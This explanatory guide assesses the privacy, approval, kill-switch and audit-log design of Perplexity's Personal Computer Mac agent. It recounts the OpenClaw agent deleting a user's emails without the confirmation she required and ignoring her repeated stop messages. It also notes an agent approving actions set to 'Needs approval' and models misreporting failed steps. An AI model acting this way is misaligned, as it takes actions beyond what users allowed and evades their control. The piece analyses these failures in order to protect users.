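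This is the most private arrangement for the lease. The local model can read the whole document and write the summary without sending either to Perplexity or another AI company. A user can partly check this by switching off Wi-Fi before starting the task. If the agent still produces the summary, it didn't need the cloud. The test can't show whether the app sends logs or other data once the connection returns.

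According to Voorhees, the agent still needs the cloud to browse the web and use online apps, and it asks for permission first. The user who wants a cheaper phone plan will therefore have to let some data leave the Mac. It is unclear how precisely the permission request shows what will be sent. This matters if the agent would send several pages of context along with one question.

Local processing also doesn't stop the agent from sharing data through an app. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, by two Google researchers (Chung and Badhe, 2026), argues that running a model on the device limits remote exposure but doesn't establish privacy if an assistant combines data from several apps, keeps what it derives from them, or delegates actions. The paper examines systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft, but its argument fits Personal Computer well. An agent that reads a bank statement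 locally and then quotes it in an email has sent the data out through Mail, even if no AI company's server was involved.

### Who can run each version?

All the local options require a paid plan and more powerful hardware than the original product. The table compares them with the cloud version that came first.

| Version | Where a task starts | Who or what decides what goes to the cloud | Who can run it |
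|---|---|---|---|
| Original Personal Computer, April 2026 | Cloud | The cloud model requests what it needs, within the access the user granted | Max subscribers, then Pro and Enterprise from May; macOS 14 or later |
| Portable Computer, August 2026 | The user's machine | The local model asks, and the user approves each step | Pro, Max and Enterprise; at launch, Linux with an Nvidia graphics card with at least 24GB of memory |
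| Hybrid compute, September 2026 | Cloud | The Privacy Gate flags data, then the user or a rule decides | Pro, Max and Enterprise; Apple silicon Mac with macOS 15 or later, 24GB minimum and 32GB recommended |
| Local-first mode, October 2026 | The Mac | The user approves | Pro, Max and Enterprise; Apple silicon Mac, 36GB recommended |

MacRumors noted that the original version doesn't need a high-performance Mac. Someone who bought a cheap Mac mini for that reason may have too little memory for the more private modes. Perplexity doesn't charge for work that a local model does, so a heavy user might recover some of the cost of a better machine. But Jon Staff, who oversees Perplexity's Mac products, conceded to Engadget that the output of a fully cloud-based system is "almost always" better.

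### What does Perplexity keep, and can it train on the data?

How Perplexity handles the data it receives depends on the type of account. According to a Perplexity help article, the company collects data from Free, Pro and Max users for AI training by default. Users can turn this off under "AI data retention" in their account preferences. The opt-out covers only data collected afterwards, and Perplexity states that it can't delete earlier training data, so a subscriber who objects to training has reason to change the setting before connecting the first folder.

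Perplexity may still keep and process data after a user opts out, to run the service, comply with the law and improve its products. According to its listing in Slack's app directory, the most explicit source on time limits, the company stores data indefinitely, can delete it on request, and deletes it 30 days after a user disables or deletes the account. It keeps the data on Amazon's servers in the United States. The listing describes the Slack app, so the same periods may not apply to everything that Personal Computer sends. Even so, the one-week limit on SPACE sessions doesn't guarantee that Perplexity deletes a summary or a conversation after a week.

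Perplexity promises enterprise customers that it will never train on their data, and it keeps their uploaded files for only seven days. Its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers prohibit them from retaining enterprise data or training on it. Organisations with at least 50 Enterprise Pro seats or one Enterprise Max seat can set their own retention periods and force deletion at any time. If a company downgrades to a consumer plan, the consumer rules apply and training is on by default.

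It is less clear what the outside providers may do with a consumer's data. The help article mentions the ban on retention only for enterprise accounts. Perplexity's *What is Enterprise Pro?* says more broadly that the agreements prevent providers from training on "Perplexity data", which could include consumers' data. But a provider that can't train on a consumer's lease might still store it for a while.

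ConductAtlas' *Perplexity AI Privacy Policy*, a summary by a site that tracks company policies, reports that Perplexity may use prompts, uploads and AI output to improve its models but excludes the content of emails from training. The exclusion presumably covers messages that arrive through a Gmail connector, but it may not cover an email the agent reads on the screen in Apple's Mail app or one the user has saved as a PDF in a connected folder. The help article doesn't mention files or messages that the agent reads on a Mac, so it is also unclear whether a lease the agent opened by itself counts as an "uploaded file" under the seven-day limit for businesses.

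## When must the agent ask, and do approvals protect the user?

According to the most detailed outside account, the agent must ask before it sends an email, posts a message, or buys or deletes anything. It can browse, run code and hand work to sub-agents without asking, and it probably reads private files without asking too. An approval request can therefore stop a mistake at the last step, if the user still reads the requests and sees enough to recognise the mistake.

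### Which actions trigger a request?

*Perplexity Computer Agent Security Risks*, by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes a tool called confirm_action, which blocks those four kinds of action until the user agrees. The tool also requires approval for deployments through Vercel and AWS, which put software on live servers. Check-ins during long tasks are optional.

The profile mostly compiles Perplexity's own documents and other people's research, and it includes no test of the approval gate. Its list of actions that need approval comes from Perplexity's May 2026 post, *How We Built Security Into Computer*. Its list of actions that don't comes from the February launch announcement for Computer, which predates Personal Computer, so Perplexity may have tightened the rules since. The profile also gives two different values for its overall risk score (6.2 and 4.00), which is a reason to treat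 its details with caution.

How well approval for deletion protects files depends on exactly which actions it covers. Overwriting a spreadsheet with wrong figures can do as much harm as deleting it, but Adversa AI doesn't list overwriting, renaming or moving files among the actions that require approval. If only a dedicated delete command triggers the approval request, a script could delete files without one, because running code needs no approval.

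Sending messages raises a similar problem. When the agent sends an email through a Gmail connector, Perplexity's software can easily recognise the request as a send. In Apple's Messages app, sending may take only a click or a press of the Return key. The gate then has to detect that this click or key press will send a message, and Perplexity hasn't explained how it does so.

Adversa AI adds that the gate "does not restrict connector-initiated workflows" but doesn't explain the phrase. It may mean only that an incoming email can start a task without approval, which is how an always-on agent is supposed to work. It could also mean that such a task can send a reply without approval, in which case the gate would not cover the tasks most likely to run while the user is asleep.

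| Action | Does the agent ask first? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email or post a message | Yes, at least through connectors | Adversa AI |
| Buy something | Yes | Adversa AI, ICAI |
| Delete something | Yes, but the coverage of files on the Mac is unclear | Adversa AI |
| Log in to a website through Comet | Yes, under Comet's 2025 rules | ICAI |
| Overwrite, rename or move a file | Not documented | None |
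| Type personal data into a web form | Not documented | None |
| Read a file or message it has access to | Probably not | Inference from the listed gates |
| Browse, run code or start sub-agents | No | Adversa AI |

### Who decides that an action is sensitive?

Perplexity could enforce approvals with a fixed rule. For example, the program that sends email would not run until the user approved, regardless of the AI model's output. Such a rule is predictable, but it treats a text about Saturday's dinner and an email with a tax return attached as equally important. It also doesn't cover actions that Perplexity forgot to list.

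The alternative is to let a model judge each case. A model can recognize that the tax return matters more than the dinner, but it can also misjudge an action, lose track of its instructions during a long task, or be misled by a planted statement that the user has already agreed.

The available accounts don't establish which method Perplexity uses. confirm_action is described as a tool, and an agent's model normally chooses which tools to call, so the model might decide when to ask. The email program might equally call confirm_action automatically. Adversa AI notes that nobody has documented a single-step bypass, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't settle the question.

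An incident with another agent shows that an instruction to ask first can fail. *The Sandbox* (thesythesis.ai, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without doing so. According to the essay, OpenClaw lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses older material in a long session because its model can consider only a limited amount of text at once.

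The essay concludes that Perplexity's checkpoints could fail in the same way, since the system has to classify correctly which actions are irreversible. That follows only if a model does the classifying. Compaction can't erase a rule in the email program's code, because that rule was never in the model's context. The incident is strong evidence against relying on the model's memory, but much weaker evidence about fixed rules.

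thesythesis.ai also objects that the user approves at the level of the managing model, while sub-agents carry out the individual steps. It compares this to a manager who approves a project plan but not each employee's actions. Here too the answer depends on where the gate sits. If it is built into the email program, a sub-agent runs into it like any other part of the system. If the managing model is responsible for asking, a sub-agent might send the email before the managing model knows about it.

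Some products ask the user for approval and also have a second model review actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, such as creating an email draft, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". Perplexity's agent wasn't among the five, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a setting works as labeled.

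Users can run a limited test by asking Personal Computer to send a few harmless emails to their own address, and saying in some of the requests that it doesn't need to check first. If the agent sends any of them without asking, the model or a user instruction can override the approval requirement. If it asks every time, that is consistent with a fixed rule but doesn't prove there is one.

### Why does it matter that reading needs no approval?

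Agents commonly ask before actions that change something, but not before reading. Glean, which makes AI software for businesses, excludes read-only actions such as searches from its confirmations, and Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires approval for anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes. This is practical because an agent looking for last month's electricity bill might open dozens of files, and asking before each one would make it slower than searching by hand.

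But a leak starts when the agent reads a file. Suppose it opens a bank statement while looking for the bill and later attaches the statement to the email to the landlord. If reading needs no approval, the user can stop the leak only by refusing to let the agent send the email. By then a cloud model may already have read the statement on Perplexity's servers, so refusing keeps it from the landlord but not from Perplexity.

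The agent might also send information without asking for approval. Browsing doesn't require approval, and a browser can transmit information by opening a web address that contains it, which attackers can exploit. Adversa AI gives Perplexity zero out of three for checks on what the agent sends out because it found no documented inspection for passwords or personal data. The sandbox restricts destinations but doesn't inspect content either. When the agent emails a permitted address, the user reading the approval request may be the only check on what the email contains.

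Analytics Insight's *Perplexity ‘Personal Computer’ Goes Live* describes a broader approval requirement, covering actions that involve sensitive data as well as those that involve external communication. If that were literally true, the agent would have to ask before using the bank statement at all. The article doesn't define sensitive data or quote Perplexity on the requirement, and the more specific list from May doesn't include sensitive data.

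Hybrid compute prompts the user about sensitive data only to choose which model should process it. A user who chooses the local model hasn't forbidden the agent to read the data or quote it later in an email.

### Does the agent ask before entering data on a website?

Comet's permission rules from November 2025 cover logins, purchases and access to personal accounts, according to ICAI. Users can choose to browse manually, let the assistant browse for them once, or allow it to act automatically when it detects an opportunity. In a post announcing the changes, quoted by LatestLY, Srinivas mentioned asking for permission to delegate a task to the assistant and "transacting on your behalf".

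Neither account mentions typing personal data into a form. During the search for a cheaper phone plan, a comparison site might ask for a name, address, date of birth and current phone number before it shows any prices. The agent could find all of these in the user's files and emails. Filling in the form isn't a login, purchase, email or message, so it may fall outside every documented rule. But it would send the user's details to a company they have never heard of, and perhaps to its advertising partners.

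Asking for approval before the agent submits the form would help, but it could come too late, because a web page can read what is typed into a field before the form is submitted. The safest point to ask is before the agent types anything. At least one rival, Anthropic's Chrome extension, asks before entering potentially sensitive information, even on sites where the user has chosen "always allow".

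Personal Computer protects passwords better than it protects addresses. At an event in spring 2026, Perplexity announced a partnership with the password manager 1Password that lets Personal Computer use tools that require a login without showing the password to the AI model, according to 9to5Mac's *Following Apple shoutout, Perplexity elaborates on Mac-native ‘Personal Computer’ platform* (2026). This keeps the model from leaking the password, but the agent can still use the account once it is logged in. The arrangement also doesn't cover a date of birth typed into a form.

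The login rule also protects less than it seems to, because people stay logged in to most websites for weeks. If Comet asks only when the agent enters a password, it will rarely ask about webmail the user is already logged in to. The rule about personal accounts would cover this case if Comet applied it on every visit, but ICAI doesn't specify how often Comet asks.

No single definition of sensitive data would suit everyone. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct someone who books through a small specialist agency, and it would be too lax for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number. They argue that users need to set such rules themselves. Personal Computer has no documented setting of this kind for individual subscribers. According to Adversa AI, administrators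 of the enterprise version can switch off connectors and restrict sub-agents. These controls are useful but much coarser than a rule about passport numbers.

### Can a user judge a request from an iPhone?

The agent is meant to work while its owner is away from the Mac, so the owner will receive many approval requests remotely. Cult of Mac described the agent as controllable from any device, such as an iPhone, a browser on another Mac or "even a hotel laptop". Perplexity's help article mentions "on-device authorization" for sensitive steps but doesn't define the term. If it means that the user has to approve some actions at the Mac itself, that would be safer but would leave overnight tasks waiting until morning.

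The launch coverage doesn't describe what an approval request looks like on an iPhone, and the details matter. For the email to the landlord, a request that reads "Send email to landlord?" gives the user almost nothing to judge, since that is what they asked for. A useful request would show the full address, the complete message and a preview of the attachment. The preview is needed because a file called "March.pdf" could be the electricity bill or the bank statement.

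Deletions are harder to judge on a phone. If the agent asks to delete 214 duplicate files, few people will check them all on a small screen. If three of the files are irreplaceable photos, a sample of ten would probably miss them. The user would do better to refuse, or to have the agent move the files to a separate folder that the user can check later on the Mac. Before approving a purchase, the user would need to see the total price, the seller and whether the charge recurs.

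The user also needs to know what prompted the agent to propose an action. If a web page, rather than the user's request, prompted it to email a document, that is the most important fact about the approval request, but a preview of the email wouldn't show it. To show it, Perplexity would have to track where each step originated, which is difficult when a model mixes instructions and content from many sources.

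thesythesis.ai raises a different objection, which is that a click on "confirm" doesn't prove who clicked. A colleague at an unlocked computer, or the next guest at that hotel laptop if the owner forgot to log out, could approve a payment. The essay wants biometric or cryptographic proof that a specific person approved a specific action. For a company that must show afterwards who authorised a contract, this is a serious gap. At home, the account holder is more likely to approve the wrong thing than to have an impostor do it, and a fingerprint check wouldn't prevent that.

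### What does two-factor authentication protect?

Two-factor authentication appears to protect the link from the iPhone to the Mac rather than sensitive actions in general. *Perplexity Launches ‘Personal Computer’ AI Assistant for Mac Users* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes a post on X in which Perplexity tied the check to tasks started from an iPhone.

The broader reading is based on AppleInsider (2026), but that article mentions sensitive actions at the end of a sentence about tasks that move from an iPhone to the Mac, so the phrase may apply only to remote tasks. The two reports are compatible if the sensitive action is giving a phone access to a Mac's files.

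On this reading, the check applies to any Mac the user reaches remotely, and it matters most for a Mac mini that runs unattended. It does not cover tasks started at the Mac or by an incoming email.

Perplexity hasn't explained whether the user passes the check only once, once per session or before every task. The second factor is also unclear. If it is a code shown on the same iPhone that starts the task, a thief with the unlocked phone can both start a task and pass the check.

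heise online's remark that Perplexity wants access to a smartphone to confirm two-factor queries points to another risk. Many banks and online services send their login codes by text message, and a Mac can receive the texts that arrive on its owner's iPhone. An agent that can read Messages could then read those codes. This is an inference from how Apple's devices work together, but a cautious user could switch off text forwarding to the agent's Mac, or use an authenticator app on a phone the agent can't reach.

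### Do people keep reading the requests?

Approval prompts protect users only if they sometimes refuse. Michael and Roesner warn that relying on frequent prompts creates a high risk of privacy fatigue, in which people get so tired of privacy decisions that they ignore warnings or grant more than they should. Four of the five agents they examined relied on such prompts at least sometimes.

Their study doesn't measure fatigue. They examined the agents by using them, without recruiting other users, and based the warning on earlier research, including studies of online privacy behaviour and complicated privacy controls. It is reasonable to expect the same behaviour with agents because the situation is so similar, but the size of the effect could differ. As far as is known, Perplexity has not published how often its users refuse a request. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because a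 user who approves nearly everything might be careless or might have an agent that rarely errs. A proper test would mix requests known to be harmful with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users catch.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two parts of the protection combine. Suppose the agent attempts 100 harmful actions over some period. Gates cover 90% of them, so the user sees 90 requests. The user refuses 70% of those, which stops 63. Of the 37 that go ahead, 10 never produced a request and the user approved the other 27. As a formula:

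share stopped = share covered by gates × share refused when shown = 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63

Perplexity could respond by requiring approval for more actions, such as filling in a form or opening a financial document. More risky actions would then need approval, but users would also get more requests about harmless ones. The table compares the original case with one that has many more prompts and one that has fewer. All the figures are assumptions.

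| Design | Requests per day | Harmful actions covered | Refused when shown | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Many more prompts | 100 | 98% | 55% | 54% |
| Fewer prompts | 8 | 80% | 85% | 68% |

With many more prompts, the gates miss almost no harmful actions, but the user is worse off. To stop 63% of harmful actions, as before, the user would have to refuse at least 64% of the harmful requests while answering five times as many prompts. Even gates that covered every harmful action wouldn't help much, because a user who refuses 70% of harmful requests would stop only 70% of those actions.

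The refusal rate could plausibly fall because harmful requests become rarer among those the user sees. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful in the original design. At 20 requests a day, the user sees a harmful one about every 25 days. With 100 requests a day and slightly better coverage, about one in 2,300 is harmful. A user who has approved 2,000 harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully.

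The calculation ignores how serious each action is. A gate that fails to stop a few files from being misplaced but catches every payment may protect the user better than its percentage suggests. The calculation also ignores what the agent does after a refusal. An agent that isn't allowed to email a document might try to upload it through a website, where no gate is documented.

Personal Computer's newer modes require more decisions from users. Besides approving emails and purchases, users may have to decide where to process flagged data in hybrid compute, and in the local-first mode they decide whether anything may go to the cloud. Each question is sensible alone, but someone who gets all of them on a phone during dinner may start approving without reading, particularly if a false alarm from the privacy classifier looks much like a request to send money.

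Fixed rules could reduce the number of questions while keeping the user in control. A user might let the agent text one friend freely, never let it attach anything from a tax folder, and require approval for everything else. Twelve of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed try to spare users work, though none fully combines that with formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. Until Perplexity offers such rules, a user can ask the agent to save its emails as drafts. The user can then open the attachments and send the emails in one sitting at the Mac.

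## What can the kill switch stop?

Perplexity promises that the kill switch will stop Personal Computer immediately, but the launch coverage doesn't explain where the switch is or how much of the system it stops. At best, the switch prevents the agent's next action. It can't recall an email the agent has already sent, and it helps only once someone notices a problem.

### What has Perplexity said about the switch?

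In March, Cult of Mac wrote that the kill switch can shut the system down immediately. Neowin called the switch remote, but Cult of Mac and The Next Web did not. None of the three reports described a button, menu or command, so a subscriber couldn't learn from them where to find the switch in an emergency.

According to Cult of Mac, users can already redirect the agent to a new priority while away, so a remote kill switch would fit the rest of the product. But redirecting an agent is a weaker control than stopping it. If the new instruction is a message to the AI model, it takes effect only after the model processes and follows it.

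Adversa AI's profile lists no kill switch among Perplexity's controls. This is only weak evidence that the switch is missing, because the profile mostly covers the cloud agent and the switch may be part of the Mac app.

The launch coverage doesn't distinguish the kill switch from pausing a task either. In most software, pausing lets a task resume later from where it left off, while stopping ends it. A kill switch for an always-on agent should end every task and prevent new ones from starting. Otherwise, a user might stop the task that is going wrong, and the next incoming email could start another.

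Stopping abruptly can also leave a task half finished. If the agent is partway through renaming the invoices in a folder, some will have new names and some old ones. Pausing after the current step would be tidier, but a hard stop is better if the user sees files disappearing.

### How did Summer Yue stop OpenClaw?

Summer Yue's trouble with her inbox in February 2026 shows how a stop command can fail. Her agent was OpenClaw, a different developer's product, so the incident is not evidence of a fault in Personal Computer. But the setup was similar. The agent ran on a Mac mini and had access to her email, and she was supervising it from her phone.

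Yue had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its configuration files. When she gave it her real inbox, it lost her instruction to wait for approval and began deleting emails.

Yue wrote in her post, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post with a description of her screenshots. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

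Yue then ran to the Mac mini. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she wrote that it hadn't stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host". By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central. (IBTimes UK wrote of thousands.)

OpenClaw had a working stop command. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" was hard-coded, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, OpenClaw recognised only "/stop" and six single words, including "stop", "abort" and "wait", and only if the message contained nothing else. Yue probably had this earlier version, in which case "STOP OPENCLAW" failed because it contained an extra word.

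The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which match two of Yue's messages, so it was probably a response to her case. It still left out "do not do that", which OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists. By default, OpenClaw now treats other messages sent during a task as guidance, which the model considers at its next step.

A stop control should therefore work outside the model, like a power button. If Perplexity's switch is a dedicated button that ends the program, stopping it doesn't depend on how the user words a request. If the user has to type a request into the chat, Personal Computer could fail in the same way.

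Yue stopped OpenClaw by killing its processes on her Mac mini, where it was running. That might not be enough to stop a Personal Computer task, which may be running on Perplexity's servers and could continue after the Mac shuts down.

### What must a complete stop reach?

The table lists the parts of the system that could keep working or restart. The fallbacks are partly inferred from how Macs and online accounts normally work.

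| Part | Evidence that the switch covers it | What the user can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mac app | Cult of Mac's general statement that it shuts the system down | Quit the app, remove its macOS permissions or shut down the Mac |
| Tasks in the cloud | The same general statement | Cancel the task from another device if possible, and revoke the connectors it uses |
| Sub-tasks given to other models | None | Revoke the connectors they use |
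| Scheduled or triggered tasks | None | Delete the schedule or trigger, or disconnect the service that sets it off |
| Saved sessions | None | Delete the session if possible, and don't reopen it |
| Connectors | None | Revoke access in Perplexity's settings and at the online service |

The Mac app is the easiest part to stop without Perplexity's help. Closing its window may not be enough, because Adversa AI describes Personal Computer as a daemon, a program that runs in the background. The user can open Activity Monitor, the Mac's list of running programs, and force any Perplexity process to quit. The user also needs to check for Comet, because the agent can work through that browser too. Removing the Accessibility permission should keep the app from clicking and typing in other apps if it restarts.

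The effect of disconnecting the Mac from the internet depends on the mode. A cloud model directing the task can no longer send instructions to the Mac, but it can continue work that needs only the cloud, such as sending email through Gmail. It might also return to the Mac's files once the connection is back, so the user should quit the app before reconnecting.

Voorhees reported that the local-first mode works offline, so disconnecting the Mac from the network may do little to stop the agent, which might keep working through a folder. Disconnecting would also keep a remote kill switch from reaching the Mac, so the user would have to stop the agent in person.

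Sub-tasks are harder to track. According to Adversa AI, Perplexity's sub-agents can start further sub-agents, and background tasks can run for hours or even months. If the switch stopped only the managing model, sub-agents might still finish tasks they had already been given. OpenClaw's documentation is more specific about what its stop command does, and Perplexity's users would benefit from the same detail. According to that documentation, the command ends the current run, clears queued follow-ups, stops any sub-agents and reports how many it stopped, but background processes need a separate command.

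Triggers and saved sessions could restart a task after the user has stopped it. Suppose the user has asked Personal Computer to file every invoice that arrives by email, and it starts filing them in the wrong place. Stopping it at noon achieves little if the next invoice triggers it again at one o'clock. A saved session is a smaller risk if it resumes only when someone opens it, but SPACE can preserve one for up to a week, and by then the user may have forgotten why they stopped it.

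A user can test much of this before relying on the switch. They could ask the agent to create an empty text file every ten seconds, save an email draft every minute through a connector, and run a small scheduled task half an hour later. If the switch works fully, no new files or drafts should appear after the user presses it from a phone, and the scheduled task shouldn't run. If the files stop but the drafts continue, the switch probably stops only the Mac.

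### When is revoking a connector the better stop?

Revoking the connector may be the most dependable way to stop an agent that is misusing an online account, because the service then refuses the agent's requests. A connector works through an OAuth token, a digital key that the service issues when the user grants access. Perplexity stores these tokens on its servers, according to Adversa AI, so they remain valid after the user quits the Mac app or shuts down the Mac.

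The user can disconnect a service in Perplexity's settings, but should also revoke Perplexity's access in the service's own settings. For Gmail, that means removing Perplexity from the list of connected apps in the Google Account. Google then blocks Perplexity's access, even if a task is still running in Perplexity's cloud. The block may not be instant, because some services accept an access token they have already issued until it expires.

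Users can also revoke access from a phone. The commands in Yue's screenshots suggest that OpenClaw reached her inbox through a command-line tool for Gmail. If so, she could probably have revoked the tool's access through her Google Account without running to the Mac mini, although few people would think of this while their emails were disappearing.

Revoking the Gmail connector doesn't stop an agent operating Apple's Mail app or reading webmail in Comet, because those use their own logins. In those cases, the user has to quit the agent, remove its macOS permissions, or sign the Mac out of the email account. Someone who can't tell which route the agent is using should shut down the Mac and revoke the connector.

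Adversa AI advises organisations to disable connectors they don't use. The advice suits home users too, since the fewer connectors they have, the faster they can revoke them all in an emergency.

### How much can happen before the user presses the switch?

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose an agent deletes one email every two seconds, no approval request interrupts it, and the user notices after five minutes:

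deletions = time until the agent stops ÷ time per deletion = 300 seconds ÷ 2 seconds = 150

Suppose the agent has deleted 150 emails by the time the user notices. If the user needs another minute to find the phone and open the right screen, the total rises to 180. If the switch then takes ten seconds to work, the agent deletes only five more. How soon the user notices therefore matters much more than whether the switch is as immediate as Perplexity promises.

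| When the agent stops | Emails deleted |
|---|---|
| After 30 seconds | 15 |
| After 5 minutes | 150 |
| After 1 hour | 1,800 |
| After 8 hours | 14,400 |

A real agent could be much faster, because a single command can delete a whole batch. But Personal Computer is supposed to ask before it deletes anything. The example applies if that gate fails, or if the agent does something the documented gates don't mention, such as overwriting files.

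An automatic limit would help more than a faster switch. If the agent had to stop after 20 deletions and wait for the user to respond, at most 20 emails would be lost, whether the user noticed after five minutes or the next morning. The launch coverage mentions no such limit for Personal Computer.

### What if the user is asleep, or the message has already gone?

A sleeping user can't press the kill switch, so overnight safety depends on the approval gates and the access the user has granted. Many people silence their phones at night, so an alert may not wake them, and someone who has just woken may not judge the situation well.

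A cautious user could quit the app before bed and disconnect any connector that can send messages. The agent would then do no work on the Mac overnight, which defeats much of the purpose of leaving a Mac mini running. As a compromise, the user could limit overnight tasks to those that need no email or messaging access, such as sorting copies of documents.

The switch also can't reverse what the agent has already done, though the user may be able to undo some actions afterwards. If the agent has just emailed a bank statement to the user's landlord, stopping it can prevent a second email, but the landlord already has the statement.

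## What does the audit trail record, and can actions be undone?

If the agent makes a mistake, such as emailing the wrong file, the user needs to know what else it did and what they can still fix. Perplexity promised help with both but has documented only part of it. Larger business customers can get detailed logs, while individual subscribers have a page of usage statistics and a side panel that Perplexity has barely described. Perplexity documents no way to undo changes to files on the Mac, and software can't recall a message that someone has already read.

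### What can an individual subscriber see?

In March Perplexity promised a full audit trail for every session. Cult of Mac listed audit logs separately, as a feature of the enterprise version of Computer, so the trail and the logs may always have been different things. Similarly, according to Adversa AI's profile, structured logs come with the Enterprise tier, while consumer and Pro subscribers have "basic activity history only" and get no alerts about unusual behaviour. The profile doesn't describe what the basic history contains.

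Perplexity's help page *Computer Analytics*, by Morales, describes an analytics page for Pro and Max subscribers that shows credits spent per day, the most-used connectors, the documents Computer has produced and average task length. Someone whose agent had emailed a bank statement might learn from the analytics page that Gmail was one of their top connectors, but not which message went to whom. Perplexity refreshes the figures once a day, so they don't help during an incident either.

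The "traceability side panel" in Computer sounds more useful. Grimes (2026) announced in *QoL improvement rolling out to Perplexity Computer* that users can hide personal financial data there when a task has used it, so the panel must show at least some of the data behind a task. It is unclear whether it also lists every action or covers steps on the Mac. MacRumors reported at the April release that the agent's actions are visible so that users can step in. That helps someone watching the screen, but not necessarily someone reviewing overnight work the next morning.

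Users can reconstruct some of what happened themselves. Mail's Sent folder and the conversations in Messages show what was sent, and Comet's browsing history shows which pages the browser visited. Sorting by modification date in Finder brings up overwritten files but not deleted ones. It doesn't reveal renames either, because renaming a file doesn't change its modification date.

These traces are a good check on Perplexity's own record because they don't depend on it. But they don't separate the agent's actions from the user's, so an email the agent sent through webmail looks like one the user sent. United Nations University raised this problem about Comet, which works inside the user's existing logins, and warned that auditors will attribute the AI's actions to the human.

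### What do business customers get?

According to Perplexity's *Audit Logs*, an organisation needs at least 50 seats or one Enterprise Max user to get audit logs. This is a tighter restriction than Adversa AI's summary suggests. A ten-person firm on Enterprise Pro gets no audit logs unless it upgrades someone to Enterprise Max.

Perplexity's help pages are also inconsistent about what the logs contain. Morales writes in *Computer for Enterprise* that they capture all Computer activity, including task execution and connector use. But the technical documentation lists only ten types of event, most of them logins, questions, answers, file transfers and changes by administrators. Only one type concerns an agent's actions, specifically automated actions in Comet, and the page gives no example of such an entry.

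The list includes no event for an approval, a sent email or a change to a file on a Mac. According to the same page, the audit trail captures "agent steps", so some of these actions may appear in the details attached to other events, or the list may be out of date. An administrator can check by running a task that includes all three and looking at the entries it produces.

### What would a useful record contain?

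*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It argues that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented systems reliably allow all three. The paper describes an action by seven things: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target, its exact arguments, the permitted scope, the time, and evidence of where the instruction came from.

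The table applies a simplified version, plus the model used, to the email with the bank statement.

| Part of the record | What the entry should show | Perplexity's enterprise log, as documented |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user's request, and any text the agent had just read | Includes the request; other text not specified |
| Action | Sent an email with "March.pdf" attached | No event type for sending |
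| Target | The landlord's full address and the file's original location | Not specified |
| Approval | Who approved it, on which device, and what preview they saw | No event type |
| Time | 21:04:12 | Included for every event |
| Model | The model that picked the attachment | Included for answers |

To prevent a repeat, the user most needs to know what triggered the action. Renaming the files would help if the agent confused two called "March.pdf", but not if a line in the landlord's email had asked for the statement.

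Recording which model ran a task matters because Perplexity changes the default. *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027* (Karo, 2026) counts three default directing models in Computer's first 68 days. A task that worked in April could therefore have failed in May because a different model was running it, and a log without model names would not show why.

The software that carries out each action should record it in the audit trail as it happens. A summary by the AI model can't replace that record, because the model can leave out a step or report a failed step as successful.

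### Who holds the log, and could the agent change it?

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. The business version handles this well, because Perplexity sends each event in real time to a web address the customer chooses. Once an entry arrives, the agent can't remove it without access to that server.

Log entries may go missing if the customer's server is down. Perplexity advises customers to monitor failed deliveries but doesn't specify how long it keeps retrying them. Customers can also have the log posted to a Slack channel, but values there are cut to 500 characters each, so the record of a long answer would be incomplete. An agent that works in Slack with an administrator's rights might also be able to delete the posts.

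For individual subscribers, Perplexity presumably keeps the history of cloud tasks on its own servers, so an agent couldn't change it by editing files on the Mac. The user, however, depends on Perplexity to preserve and show that history. The local-first mode is less clear, because the record may stay on the Mac along with the model and the agent. If it is an ordinary file, an agent with broad access to the disk could delete it, perhaps while clearing old logs to free up space.

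### How private is the log?

A full record of an agent's work on someone's email and files copies some of their contents. Perplexity's enterprise log includes the complete text of each answer, along with the user's email address and IP address. If an employee asks Computer to summarise a letter from a hospital, the summary ends up in the employer's log. Even 500 characters of text in a Slack channel can reveal a diagnosis.

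Deleting the task may not remove this copy, because Perplexity has no control over entries it has already delivered to the employer's server. The employer has to delete those separately.

Anthropic's audit-log export for business customers, by contrast, covers the past 180 days and identifies chats and projects only by ID, without their titles or contents. An organisation's primary owners can export the chats separately. A company can more safely show such a log to an outside auditor, but couldn't use it alone to establish what an agent had written to a landlord.

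As a compromise, Perplexity could keep actions, recipients and times in the main log and store the contents separately for a shorter period. The option to hide financial data in the side panel is more limited. It protects against someone looking over the user's shoulder, but the announcement doesn't mention deleting the data from the record.

### Which actions can the user reverse?

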